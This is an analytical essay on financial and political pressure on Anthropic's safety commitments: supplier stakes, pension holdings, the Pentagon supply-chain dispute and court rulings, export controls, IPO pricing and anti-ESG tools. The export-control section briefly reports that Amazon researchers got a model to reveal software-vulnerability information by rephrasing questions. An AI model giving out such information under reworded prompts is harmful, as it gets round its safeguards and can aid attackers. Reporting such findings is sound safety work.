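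Fried doubts that OpenAI's 2025 structure fixes this. Nearly every Foundation director also sits on the company's board, and he says that Altman selected the current board. The attorneys general of California and Delaware made the Foundation's safety role a condition of the restructuring, which gives it some protection. But if investors won't pay a good price for shares in a company structured this way, Fried expects OpenAI to ask the attorneys general to relax the terms. That would be a direct case of the cost of capital changing a safety arrangement, and it could happen even if no investor had political motives.

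In June, Fried preferred Anthropic's trust because a large enough majority of investors could abolish it, which gave the trustees a reason not to go too far. After the listing, investors can't do that without all seven founders. This makes the trust safer from shareholders, but by Fried's reasoning it also removes one of the checks that made it workable.

### Suppliers that are also shareholders

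Amazon owns 14.6% of Anthropic and Google owns 13.4%, according to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026), but neither can vote those shares on general matters. Alongside the public offering, Anthropic sold another $26 billion of non-voting stock to seven companies: Google, Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom, Micron, Microsoft and an arm of the chipmaker TSMC. Five of the seven already supplied it with chips or computing, directly or through partners.

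Suppliers' leverage comes from contracts. Anthropic has promised to spend roughly $900 billion over many years, nearly all of it on computing. That is almost eight times what it kept from the two share sales. The contracts determine when Anthropic can draw on a supplier's financing, which deliveries must come first, and what happens if it doesn't pay rent. Broadcom, for example, supplies equipment, offers loans to help pay for it, and now owns about $1 billion of Anthropic stock.

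If a pension fund with a $500 million stake dislikes a usage limit, it can sell, and somebody else will buy the shares at nearly the same price. If Amazon or Google held back computing capacity, Anthropic might need a year or more to replace it, because data centres take that long to build. Amodei recognised a softer form of this pressure in a 2025 memo about raising money from Gulf states, writing that an investor's implicit promise of future money creates "soft power" that is harder to resist. He proposed seeing how much the company could raise without conditions and refusing if investors asked for them.

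The listing has weakened this kind of soft power. Google's $10 billion purchase and AMD's $2.5 billion purchase counted toward financing that each had already promised on conditions, so Anthropic now has that cash whether or not the conditions are met. It kept about $117 billion from the sales, and about $70.7 billion of its computing commitments fall due in the year after September 2026, so it shouldn't need a supplier's loan to pay that year's bills.

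Suppliers also have reasons not to pressure a lab. Amazon's preferred stock in Anthropic rose in value by $50.5 billion in the second quarter of 2026 alone, according to AllMind, so pressuring the lab would damage Amazon's own accounts. It had also promised more money, and Augment's *Anthropic's S-1* put Amazon's total commitment at up to $33 billion, some of it dependent on milestones.

Suppliers mostly want more sales. A chipmaker earns more if labs train larger models sooner, so Nvidia has little reason to welcome a six-week delay, let alone an industry-wide slowdown. Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell Claude to their cloud customers and would lose business if a safety rule kept a model off the market. Google also competes with Anthropic, so a delay at Anthropic could help its Gemini models. Microsoft has money in both OpenAI and Anthropic, so it loses less than most if one of the two falls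 behind. In November 2025, Microsoft agreed to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic and Nvidia agreed to invest up to $10 billion, according to Caproasia.

None of this shows that a supplier has pressed Anthropic to weaken a safety position, and Zinner gives the same caution about the contract rights. But Google, Microsoft and Nvidia also have defence contracts, so a government that can't influence Anthropic's shareholder votes could try to influence the companies that supply Anthropic's computing.

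### How pension money reaches the labs

Public pension funds usually invest in AI labs through venture capital firms. They commit money as limited partners, who supply cash but don't decide what the firm buys. The firm then buys shares in a lab, often years before the public can.

Hornstein's *An Anthropic Windfall Could Await State Pension Funds* reported in October 2026 that some of the biggest public pension plans were about to profit from Anthropic. The article covers states as politically different as Massachusetts and Republican-run South Carolina, as well as Spark Capital, the venture firm that led one of Anthropic's early funding rounds.

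Limited partners may not like the investment. In March 2025 the venture firm Notable Capital put about 10% of the US part of a fund into Anthropic, at a valuation of $61.5 billion. *How Three Investors Turned Early Anthropic Bets Into a 15x IPO Windfall* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the choice baffled the firm's backers, and that such stakes were worth about 15 times their cost after the listing. If a pension fund had committed $50 million to a venture fund that made the same choice, $5 million of its money would have gone into Anthropic and become about $75 million, before the venture firm took its fees and share of the profits.

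The second route is index funds, through which most public pension funds already own Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Nvidia. They will own Anthropic too as index providers add it. The first holdings will be small, because the main indexes count only the shares that are free to trade. A fund with $20 billion in an index of the whole $70 trillion American market would hold about $23 million of Anthropic if only the $81 billion of stock in the public offering counted, and $500 million if all $1.75 trillion of its stock counted.

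### What a state official could sell

Suppose a newly elected state treasurer wants the pension fund to stop holding Anthropic shares. If the fund holds them in its own name, the treasurer, or the board that runs the fund, can order a sale within days, subject to the duty to act in pensioners' interests. The fund can also tell a manager who runs a separate account for it to exclude Anthropic.

An index fund that pools many clients' money can't drop a company for just one client. A state that wants to exclude a company would have to leave the pooled fund and pay for a custom version. A large state fund can do this, but it may cost more each year.

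Venture stakes are the hardest to sell. The pension fund owns part of a partnership, not shares in a lab, and it can't make the partnership sell. It could sell its whole interest to another investor, probably at a discount, but it would also give up its stakes in dozens of other companies. The treasurer may only have to wait, though. After a lab goes public, venture firms eventually sell their shares and pass on the cash, or give the shares to limited partners such as the pension fund. If the fund receives shares, the treasurer can sell them, which would also mean collecting the profit.

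The founders keep their 50.1% of the votes no matter how many shares the official sells, and the share price hardly moves. If officials who control 1% of all wealth excluded a $1.75 trillion lab, its cost of capital would rise by about one basis point, according to the exclusion formula with the earlier inputs. This would cost the lab about $200 million in another share sale as large as Anthropic's.

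### Investors who want more caution

Some investors buy into a lab because they want it to be careful. The Omidyar Network, the Ford Foundation and the Nathan Cummings Foundation invested $5 million in Anthropic in 2024, according to ImpactAlpha's *impact investors look for the alpha in responsible AI*. Omidyar called its talks with the company productive, and two of the three publicly backed its stance against the Pentagon. But $5 million was far less than 0.1% of the company, and Anthropic's usage limits did not depend on these investors. Their support may have helped its reputation more than its finances.

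Other investors worry about what their money already funds. Open MIC's *Anthropic and Washington* describes research by several advocacy groups, including Open MIC, which organises shareholders of technology companies. They identified 32 private companies whose generative AI is in use or on sale for military purposes. More than 180 pension funds around the world had invested in companies developing high-risk AI. That count doesn't show how much money is involved, since it includes a fund whether it invested $1 million or $1 billion. It does suggest that many teachers and hospital workers are invested in military AI without having chosen to be.

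Investors in listed companies can put proposals about AI to a vote. In December 2023 Arjuna Capital, a sustainable investment firm, asked Microsoft to report on the risk of AI-generated misinformation and won about a fifth of the votes. A year later the National Legal and Policy Center, a conservative group, asked the company to report on how it obtains data to train AI and won more than a third. Conservative proposals against ESG policies usually get one or two percent, so activists from either side seem able to win ordinary investors' votes on AI. Both proposals asked only for reports, so neither would have stopped Microsoft from releasing anything.

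The results at Meta and Alphabet need adjusting for the founders' votes. If Zuckerberg casts 60% of the votes at Meta against a proposal and it still gets 20% of the total, half of the remaining votes supported it. At Alphabet, where the founders have slightly more than half the votes, support among other shareholders is roughly double the published figure when the founders vote against a proposal. A proposal there could fail even with the support of nearly every outside shareholder.

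Even getting a proposal to a vote has become harder. Besides the SEC's 2025 change of policy, in the 2026 season the agency's staff stopped ruling on most companies' requests to leave proposals off the ballot, so companies could leave them off without a ruling and risk a lawsuit. A 2025 Texas law also lets listed companies in the state require a shareholder to own $1 million of stock, or 3% of the voting shares, before filing a proposal. SpaceX is a Texas company. At Anthropic, a long-standing SEC rule would require anyone who bought shares at the listing to hold at least $25,000 of them for a year before filing, so those buyers could not file proposals until November 2027.

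## Anthropic's dispute with the Trump administration and its price of capital

In early 2026 the Department of War asked Anthropic to give up two usage limits, and Anthropic refused. The government then used several of its direct powers against the company, which was raising money and preparing to list its shares. The dates matter because investors agreed on prices at several points during the dispute and could react only to what had already happened.

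### From a contract clause to a blacklist

The fullest account of the dispute is Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Defense Department awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. That autumn the department asked Anthropic to drop every restriction on military use and accept a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the department to put "any lawful use" wording into all its AI contracts.

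Hegseth met Dario Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the clause. If it refused, he would label it a supply-chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without restrictions. Lin later pointed out that the first threat treats Anthropic as a danger, while the second treats it as essential to national security.

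Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next afternoon Trump called Anthropic a "radical left, woke company" and ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology. A little over an hour later Hegseth announced the designation and told every contractor, supplier and partner of the military to end all commercial activity with Anthropic. Taken literally, his order covered Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which sell to the military and supply Anthropic's computing.

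Within hours OpenAI announced its own deal to provide AI to the Pentagon. In a memo that later leaked, Amodei told his staff that the deal's "safety layer" was "safety theater". Hegseth signed the formal designation on 3 March.

### The government's reasons and the company's

Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with Anthropic, gave the department's reasons in a four-page memo. He wrote that AI models are easy to manipulate, and that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. He complained that the company wanted an approval role in operational decisions. He later said that Anthropic's leaders had told the department at a December meeting that it would have to call them in real time to get an exception to one of the limits.

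Michael also objected that Anthropic was using the negotiations for publicity and that one of its executives had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in an operation abroad. According to press reports that Anthropic gave the court, the operation was the January raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) adds that Anthropic suggested the episode was a misunderstanding.

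The department's worry applies even if everyone acts in good faith. An AI lab trains every new version of its model, so a military that relies on the model also relies on the lab's judgment about what the model should refuse. Thayer (2026) made this case in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supported the government in court. He accepted that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but argued that a supplier of critical AI creates uncertainty for the military if it reserves control over lawful uses.

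Anthropic replied that it had no such control over a model already in use. The limits were contract terms that it had no technical means of enforcing. It couldn't see the department's prompts, and it couldn't alter or shut down an installed model. The department and its cloud providers tested each new version before using it. Amodei had also told the department that he didn't object to Claude's use in the disputed operation, and he had offered to help it switch suppliers.

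### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because the designation rested on two different laws. Lin suspended all the measures before her on 26 March, and on 27 August she ruled for the company on nearly every claim. The first law, from 2010, defines a supply-chain risk as the danger that "an adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system, and she found that Anthropic didn't meet this definition. She also found that nothing in the law let Hegseth order contractors to stop all dealings with a company.

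Lin also ruled that officials had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its speech. She cited the two social media posts and the memo's complaints about Anthropic's conduct in the press. She quoted an email that Michael sent Amodei on 4 March, the day after the designation, saying "we are very close here" on a new contract. Lin thought the email was hard to reconcile with a genuine fear of sabotage.

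The second law, from 2018, gives the federal appeals court in Washington sole authority over challenges. On 8 April that court declined to suspend the designation while it considered the case. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* reports that the court weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interfering with the military's AI supply during a war. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the judges still expected Anthropic to suffer "some irreparable harm".

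On 25 September, the D.C. Circuit ruled two to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), with Judge Gregory Katsas in the majority, to uphold the department's decision to exclude Claude from its supply chain. The 2018 law at issue covers the risk that "any person" may manipulate a product to deny its function. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), by a trade group that backed Anthropic in court, explains that the majority took "manipulate" to mean little more than skilfully operating or controlling something, a reading under which the company's motives don't matter.

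Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She thought the words around "manipulate" in the law, such as "sabotage", show that Congress had deceptive acts in mind, whereas Anthropic had been open about its limits. She warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label.

The two rulings interpret the laws in compatible ways, because the laws define the risk differently. Katsas wrote that his court had "no quarrel" with Lin on that point. The rulings conflict on speech. Lin thought the government had retaliated against a critic, while Katsas thought it had excluded a supplier for refusing a contract term and that Anthropic's support for AI regulation had nothing to do with it. If Katsas's view prevails, campaigning for a safety bill would remain protected speech, but a lab could lose all its defence business over a usage limit in a contract.

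On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that it would probably agree. He cited three major cases since 2018 in which the court had reversed rulings that favoured the executive branch. For now Anthropic remains excluded from the department's own systems, and the exclusion also binds contractors working on those systems. Lin's ruling rejected the much broader bans on use by other agencies and on contractors' unrelated dealings with Anthropic.

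### The June export controls

On Friday 12 June the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and the company took both offline. Roytburg called the trigger strange because it seems to have been Amazon, one of Anthropic's biggest investors. According to press reports, Amazon's researchers tested Fable after its release and found that it would reveal information about software vulnerabilities if they rephrased a question. They took this finding to the White House, although some reports say they went to Anthropic first.

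Anthropic called the flaws minor and said rival models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, would give the same information without any trick. In a signed letter, dozens of security executives called the ability a normal feature of any model that can write secure code. Chris Wysopal, who signed it, noted that companies use the same models to find flaws in their own software, so taking them offline also hurts defenders.

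Amazon had a lot to lose, since its stake in Anthropic accounted for over half of its record profit in the previous quarter. But it also sells competing models, and David Linthicum, a cloud analyst, thought Amazon would often see Anthropic as "the enemy". The more charitable explanation is that the researchers' findings alarmed Amazon. Either way, the reports describe Amazon raising a safety concern, so they aren't evidence of an investor pressing a lab to be less careful. They suggest that an investor without votes can hurt a lab more by talking to the government than by selling its shares.

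Hegseth treated the episode as proof that he had been right to remove Anthropic. The department said it had moved at least two-thirds of its AI work off the company's models. Stanciuc reports that the controls had ended by late October, when Anthropic's prospectus listed their possible return as a risk.

### How investors reacted

The Pentagon contract itself was small relative to Anthropic's revenue. It was worth up to $200 million over two years, or at most $100 million a year, while Anthropic's annualised revenue in February was about $14 billion. The usual press figure of roughly 1% of revenue overstates the contract's share because it compares the full two-year value with one year's sales. J.D. Russell, who runs the investment firm Alpha Funds and holds a stake in Anthropic, expected no real harm because it was "really just one contract".

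The wider bans were a bigger threat. Anthropic told Lin's court that they could cut its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars" and its revenue from defence contractors and similar clients by 50% to 100%. More than a hundred corporate customers had contacted the company about the dispute, and investors had raised similar concerns. One partner with a multimillion-dollar annual contract replaced Claude with a competitor's model in its work for the Food and Drug Administration. Anthropic supplied these figures as the plaintiff, but the government didn't rebut them.

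In the week after the designation, Mathews (2026) interviewed six investors for *Anthropic's investors could be the key to ending its Pentagon standoff*. Jacques Tohme of Amerocap said he "did not agree" with Anthropic's position. Russell respected the two limits but regretted that the argument had become public, and he pointed out that America's adversaries face far fewer constraints. Alberto Emprin of 3LB Seed Capital praised Amodei as a champion of ethics. Patrick Hable of 3 Comma Capital expected the dispute to help the company overall and said Amodei had done the right thing even if it didn't.

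Six of roughly 270 shareholders is a small sample, and people who agree to an interview may hold stronger views than the rest. Some of those interviewed had invested through intermediaries, and one had recently sold. Everyone who bought into Anthropic also knew that it talked a great deal about safety. One investor remembered Amodei twisting in his seat at a dinner in 2023 as he described the dangers of AI. Investors put off by this had probably already invested elsewhere, so Anthropic's shareholders were likely to be more tolerant of it than investors in general.

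Anthropic's largest investors responded to the dispute in private. Semafor reported that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, met Hegseth and declined to take Anthropic's side when the dispute came up. Reuters reported that Jassy also met Amodei. The venture firms Lightspeed and Iconiq contacted other investors to look for a solution. Mathews doesn't report that any of these investors told Amodei to drop the limits, and Amodei kept them.

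Other investors, including the Nathan Cummings Foundation, the American Federation of Teachers and the Interfaith Center on Corporate Responsibility, joined an appeals court brief supporting Anthropic. These are mostly small or non-profit investors that already choose investments partly by their values, so their support is weak evidence of what a large fund would have paid for the shares.

The closest reported case to a political boycott is that of 1789 Capital, an investment firm founded to oppose ESG, where Donald Trump Jr. is a partner. It reportedly passed on an earlier Anthropic round over politics, though a partner later said, "You have to own it." The reports don't give the amount it would have invested, but even $500 million would have been less than 2% of the $30 billion that Anthropic raised in February, all of it from other investors. Allowing for new shares sold since, investors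 who bought in February had roughly quadrupled their money by the end of the first day of trading in November, so a fund that stayed out for political reasons gave up far more than Anthropic did.

### What investors paid

Anthropic raised $30 billion in February at a valuation of $380 billion, before the designation. It raised another $65 billion in late May, after Lin had suspended the bans but before the export controls. Particle News' *Anthropic files confidential S-1 as it eyes a possible IPO* puts the valuation at about $965 billion and reports that annualised revenue had risen from roughly $14 billion to $47 billion.

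The share of the company that existing owners give up in a funding round is a simple measure of the price of capital. In February they gave up about 7.9% for $30 billion, and in May they gave up 6.7% for $65 billion. At the February valuation, they would have given up about 17% in the May round.

Lenders were also still willing to deal with Anthropic. Augment reported in June that banks were finding lenders for a lease of AI chips worth about $36 billion. Without the interest rate, though, outsiders can't tell whether the lenders charged extra for the political risk.

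Anthropic filed a confidential draft of its prospectus on 1 June and published the first public version on 26 October. It expected to sell its shares for between $70 and $78 but set the price at $83. That was $9 above the middle of the range, which brought in almost $9 billion more across 980 million shares. The shares opened at $111.50 on 19 November (Revell, 2026, *Anthropic makes stock market debut*). They closed that day 17% above the $83 sale price, which valued the company at about $1.75 trillion.

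The shares fell below $83 within a week, Thomas Terrats reported in Fortune. By 4 December they were at roughly $120, about 45% above $83, according to a later Fortune article.

Anthropic's shares rose 17% on their first day, which is ordinary for an American listing, but the company would have raised about $14 billion more if it had sold them at that day's closing price. The exclusion formula put the cost of a refusal by the owners of 5% of all wealth at only $1 billion. Ordinary uncertainty about what a new stock is worth can easily hide a political penalty of that size.

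### The warning in the prospectus

Anthropic warns in its prospectus that its dealings with policymakers and its public positions on AI could expose it to "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action". The prospectus mentions criticism from "influential political figures" without naming Trump, who had attacked Amodei online in September. Stanciuc reports that the possible consequences include investigations, selective enforcement, and worse treatment in government contracts or visa decisions for staff. The company also disclosed a Federal Trade Commission inquiry and said its deals with Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Broadcom could attract antitrust scrutiny. It expects to continue its political advocacy.

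These warnings are "risk factors", a standard part of every prospectus. American securities law lets shareholders sue a company that leaves out an important risk, but companies rarely suffer for listing risks that never materialise, so they list almost everything. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, counts about 94 pages of risks, including "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", in a filing of roughly 300 pages.

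A risk factor in a prospectus discloses that something might cost the company money, but not how likely that is or how much it would cost, and an investor needs both to adjust the price. Suppose the broad federal bans would cost Anthropic $3 billion of revenue a year, about 6% of the annualised figure in May. If the company's value fell in proportion, it would lose about $60 billion. Two investors who read the same risk factor could then take $6 billion or $30 billion off their valuations, depending on whether they saw a 10% or a 50% chance of the bans returning.

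Some of the warnings concern events that had already happened. Nolan reports that the Pentagon dispute could cause "significant reputational harm" however the litigation ends, and that customers may delay purchases or ask for more contractual protection. That fits what customers were telling the company in March. But this warning is about lost sales, which would hurt investors whatever their politics.

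### Does the rising price mean the stance was free?

The government argued to Lin that Anthropic didn't need a permanent order to protect it, because the company had gained value, was still speaking freely and had not yet lost its federal contracts. Lin answered that this reflected her March injunction, which had restored the previous state of affairs. Investors bought shares in May while the injunction was protecting Anthropic from the worst of the bans, so the May price can't show what the bans would have cost.

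By November investors knew about the export controls and the government's victory in the appeals court, and they still paid more than Anthropic had initially asked. This is better evidence that the dispute hadn't deterred most of them, but outsiders can't tell from the $83 sale price what investors would have paid without the dispute. If politics raised investors' required return by half a percentage point, then under the earlier assumptions of a 10% return and 5% growth, it lowered the share price by about 9%. In that case, the shares would have sold for about $91 without the dispute, and Anthropic would have raised roughly $8 billion more.

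Anthropic's revenue more than tripled between February and late May. Its valuation rose more slowly, so revenue growth is enough to explain the whole rise. Dividing each company's valuation by its annualised revenue makes their prices comparable. OpenAI's figures below come from its March announcement that it had closed a $122 billion round and was earning about $2 billion a month.

| Private round in 2026 | Valuation | Annualised revenue | Valuation divided by revenue |
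|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, February | $380 billion | $14 billion | 27 |
| OpenAI, March | $852 billion | $24 billion | 36 |
| Anthropic, late May | $965 billion | $47 billion | 21 |

Anthropic's multiple fell by about a quarter during the dispute and was well below OpenAI's, even though Anthropic was growing very quickly. Someone who believes markets impose political penalties might see one in these figures. If the multiple had stayed at 27, the company would have been worth almost $1.3 trillion in May.

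There are more ordinary explanations. A multiple usually falls as a company grows, because investors have already paid for some of the growth they expect. The gap between the two labs also predates the designation. Anthropic agreed its February price two weeks earlier, and OpenAI announced the price behind its March valuation on 27 February, the same day as Hegseth's post. Investors may have valued ChatGPT's much larger audience, and the two companies may count sales through cloud partners differently. A second OpenAI round in May would help separate out the effect of the dispute, but that comparison isn't available.

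SpaceX's June listing is even less useful. Most of the company's revenue comes from rockets and satellite internet, so dividing its value by its revenue can't show what investors thought of SpaceXAI, the lab inside it.

### Amazon's and Alphabet's shares

Anthropic had no traded shares in February, and the designation's effect on the share prices of two of its largest owners, Amazon and Google's parent, Alphabet, would be too small for an event study to find. Suppose Amazon already owned about 14.6% of Anthropic, as it did after the listing. At the February valuation, that stake would have been worth around $55 billion, or 2.5% of Amazon's market value of roughly $2.2 trillion. If the designation had cut Anthropic's value by a fifth, Amazon's shares should have fallen by 0.5%. They often move three times that much in a day for unrelated reasons.

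The same loss would have meant a fall of less than 0.3% for Alphabet, because its stake was a little smaller and the company is larger.

The timing also weakens the test. Hegseth posted after the stock market had closed on a Friday, so the first full day of trading after his post was Monday 2 March. War with Iran had begun over the weekend and moved the whole market. Amazon had also announced a large investment in OpenAI that Friday. Even a big move in Amazon's shares on Monday would have had at least three possible causes.

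Anthropic's own shares now allow a better test. If the appeals court grants or denies a rehearing, investors will react within minutes, and the change in share price will measure part of the label's cost to the company. But the price has been swinging so widely that the effect would probably have to be several percent to stand out, and the price may already reflect part of it.

### The surge in users

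Anthropic gained customers from the dispute too. Mathews reports that Claude became the most downloaded app in both Apple's and Google's stores in the days after OpenAI announced its Pentagon deal. Anthropic said more people signed up on Monday 2 March than on any previous day.

A basic Claude subscription costs $20 a month, or $240 a year, so only about 420,000 new subscribers who stayed would replace the $100 million a year from the lost contract. If the broader bans had cost the company $3 billion a year, it would have needed about 12.5 million. Neither figure allows for the cost of serving these users, which is considerable for AI models.

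Most people who download an app never pay for it, and Anthropic hasn't published how many of the new users did. Political enthusiasm can also fade quickly, as Goya's extra sales did within three weeks. The surge can't explain much of the $33 billion rise in annualised revenue. Axios attributed Anthropic's lead over other AI companies largely to its early focus on business customers, who were unlikely to choose Claude because of a week of headlines.

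Those customers wanted more of Claude than Anthropic could supply. Particle News reports that demand had strained the company's computing capacity, and that it had rented a large data centre linked to Elon Musk, whose own lab competes with it. The refusal probably cost Anthropic less than it would have cost a lab with spare capacity, because Anthropic could sell the computing a lost customer would have used to another customer.

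## Could anti-ESG tools be turned on AI safety commitments?

The federal government could hurt Anthropic directly because it buys AI, writes export rules and controls defence contracts. State officials who dislike a lab's safety positions would mostly have to use the blacklists, lawsuits and pension fund votes from the fight over ESG.

### An imagined AI blacklist

If Texas passed a version of Senate Bill 13 that targeted AI refusals instead of energy boycotts, the comptroller would have to list any company that "refuses lawful government uses" of its AI without an ordinary business purpose, and state funds would have to sell its shares.

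The wording comes from the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, but it might not apply to Anthropic. ABC7 News' *Anthropic 'cannot in good conscience accede' to military use of its AI* quotes Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell, who wanted Claude "for all lawful purposes" but called mass surveillance of Americans illegal. If he was right, a lab that won't help with such surveillance hasn't refused a lawful use. Anthropic's other limit covers fully autonomous weapons because, Amodei said, current models are too unreliable to run them. Declining to sell a product for a job it can't do safely has a very ordinary business purpose.

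If the legislator deleted the exception for business purposes, the list would cover nearly the whole industry, because AI companies commonly forbid some legal uses. In 2024, for example, Microsoft barred American police departments from using OpenAI's models on its cloud for facial recognition.

Congress could also change what counts as lawful. The Senate's draft defence bill would ban the military from using AI to monitor, track, profile or target individuals in the United States and require "appropriate levels of human judgment" over lethal force, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026). If that became law, there would be much less to punish through the state list.

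Texas's original list covers only publicly traded companies. An AI version with the same limit could include Anthropic, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and SpaceX but not OpenAI, which hasn't listed its shares.

Whether the law raises a free speech problem depends on what it punishes. Judge Albright's now-suspended ruling against Senate Bill 13 rested partly on the fact that the law covers speech. Judge Ho defended the law by arguing that a state may choose where it spends money. That argument would suit a law about contract terms, but it would apply poorly if the comptroller listed a lab for backing a safety bill. Even the judges who upheld the Pentagon's exclusion of Anthropic thought the company's support for regulation had nothing to do with the Pentagon's decision.

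A state that listed labs for refusing the Pentagon would also be interfering in a federal matter, which Texas wasn't doing when it defended oil companies. In 2000 the Supreme Court struck down a Massachusetts law that penalised companies with business in Burma when they bid for state contracts, because Congress had set its own policy on Burma. The list might fail for the same reason if Congress passed rules like the Senate's.

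### What the funds would have to sell

*State Pension Funds Have at Least $578 Billion Riding on Tumbling AI* (Ehsan 2026) reports a nonprofit's count of state pension money in AI stocks. The Texas procedure gives funds 30 days to report their holdings in companies on the state's list, and some would struggle to do so. Anthony Randazzo of Equable, a pension research group, says some public pensions "don't have good regular reporting on where their public equities are" (Royal 2026, *Are public pensions embracing AI too much?*).

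Even once found, the shares aren't easy to sell, because many are held through pooled index funds and venture partnerships. Boards would also have a strong argument for using the exemptions. A fund that sold a $25 million stake in Anthropic at the February 2026 price for political reasons would have missed a gain of about $75 million by the end of the first day of trading.

Politicians would have to explain a sale to retirees. Four days after the listing, WWAY's *North Carolina's Anthropic investment could benefit state workers, retirees* (2026) reported the gain to local viewers. It is hard to imagine a treasurer wanting to announce a sale after that story.

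The contract part of the Texas law would cause a different problem, because Amazon, Google and Microsoft all sell Claude to their cloud customers. If the clause applied only to the lab, a state agency could keep using Claude through one of them. If it applied to resellers too, Texas might have to stop buying cloud services from all three.

### What states have actually proposed

No state treasurer, attorney general or legislature seems to have proposed an investment blacklist for AI safety positions. In October 2026, state treasurers were still warning credit rating agencies not to use ESG in their ratings (McGeever, 2026, *State treasurers warn agencies against using ESG to decide credit ratings*).

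The closest proposal is a state procurement bill, the Idaho Legislature's *House Bill 687* (2026), which would allow state agencies to use only language models developed in line with "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality". The House passed it by 56 votes to 11 on 2 March 2026 and sent it to a Senate committee, and the legislature's record shows no later action.

StateScoop's *Idaho lawmakers consider banning pro-DEI chatbots inside state government* describes how the proposal came about. A resident told state representative John Shirts that the corrections department was paying about $1 million a year to Recidiviz, a criminal justice software company. Shirts read the company's website and objected to its language on diversity, equity and inclusion. But most of the Recidiviz tools in Idaho don't use AI, and the department had looked for another supplier and found none.

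Another Republican, Ben Fuhriman, asked how an agency would know whether a model was neutral. Shirts had no clear answer, but Fuhriman still voted for the bill. The bill gave agencies no time to prepare and made vendors pay to replace a model that broke the rules. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, guessed that many agencies would ban AI systems to be safe. The Mountain States Policy Center, a think tank, warned that small vendors would give up on state contracts and that the bill would force companies to reveal trade secrets.

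Recidiviz removed its diversity page sometime in the year before the House vote. It hasn't explained why, and many companies removed theirs after Trump returned to office. If Shirts's questions were the reason, he changed a company's public statements without passing anything.

Attorneys general can also use consumer protection law. In July 2025 Andrew Bailey, then Missouri's attorney general, wrote to Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Meta to ask whether they had trained their chatbots to distort facts while advertising them as neutral (Missouri Attorney General, *Attorney General Bailey Fights To Expose Big Tech Censorship Of President Trump*). He complained that the chatbots had allegedly ranked Trump last among recent presidents on antisemitism, according to Platformer's *The campaign to make it illegal for ChatGPT to criticize Trump*. Such a ranking is an opinion, which a state can hardly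 punish as false advertising, and no lawsuit seems to have followed.

A state fund could also follow Florida's suit against Target and claim that a lab misled shareholders about the risks of its safety positions. Anthropic has made such a claim difficult by listing political backlash among the risks in its prospectus.

### The subscribers' antitrust suit

On 18 September 2026, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued OpenAI, Anthropic, SpaceXAI and Google in federal court in California. They want to represent all paying US subscribers. They allege that the companies illegally agreed to slow AI development, which made the subscriptions less valuable.

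Most of the plaintiffs' evidence is public. On 12 September Amodei published an essay calling for the industry to slow down together, and Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind each expressed agreement the same day. The suit also cites a July statement by senior employees of several labs about "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*).

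The antitrust theory against AI labs is simpler than the one in the coal case. Texas and its allies have to show that asset managers pressed coal companies and that this pressure reduced output. AI labs compete directly with each other, so an agreement between them to hold back would itself be the restraint, even with no investor involved.

The evidence of an agreement is weaker, though, because the asset managers had joined groups with written commitments, while the AI executives had only endorsed an essay. In it, Amodei asked the government to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", which may mean he had not yet made a deal with his competitors. Altman's reply was less helpful to the defence, since he said OpenAI didn't need to wait for an antitrust exemption to start work (Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws*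 (2026)).

Harm is also harder to measure than it is for coal, which can be counted in tons, because nobody can observe the chatbot that subscribers would have had without a slowdown. If a jury nevertheless decided that a $20 monthly subscription had lost 5% of its value, each subscriber would be owed $1 a month. With 50 million subscribers, damages would be $600 million a year, which American antitrust law would triple to $1.8 billion. The labs could afford that, but their lawyers would tell them to stop discussing pauses with each other.

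The plaintiffs don't object to a lab slowing down on its own, or to labs asking Congress for rules or for an exemption. Their lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, warned that AI "could kill us all" if private deals between the companies controlled its safety. Anthropic's six-week delay in pretraining would therefore be legal if the company made the decision alone.

But labs find it hardest to slow down alone, and Anthropic loosened its Responsible Scaling Policy for that reason. Agreeing with rivals to slow down together would remove that difficulty but create an antitrust problem. That leaves the labs waiting for legislation, and Trump rejected their calls for regulation.

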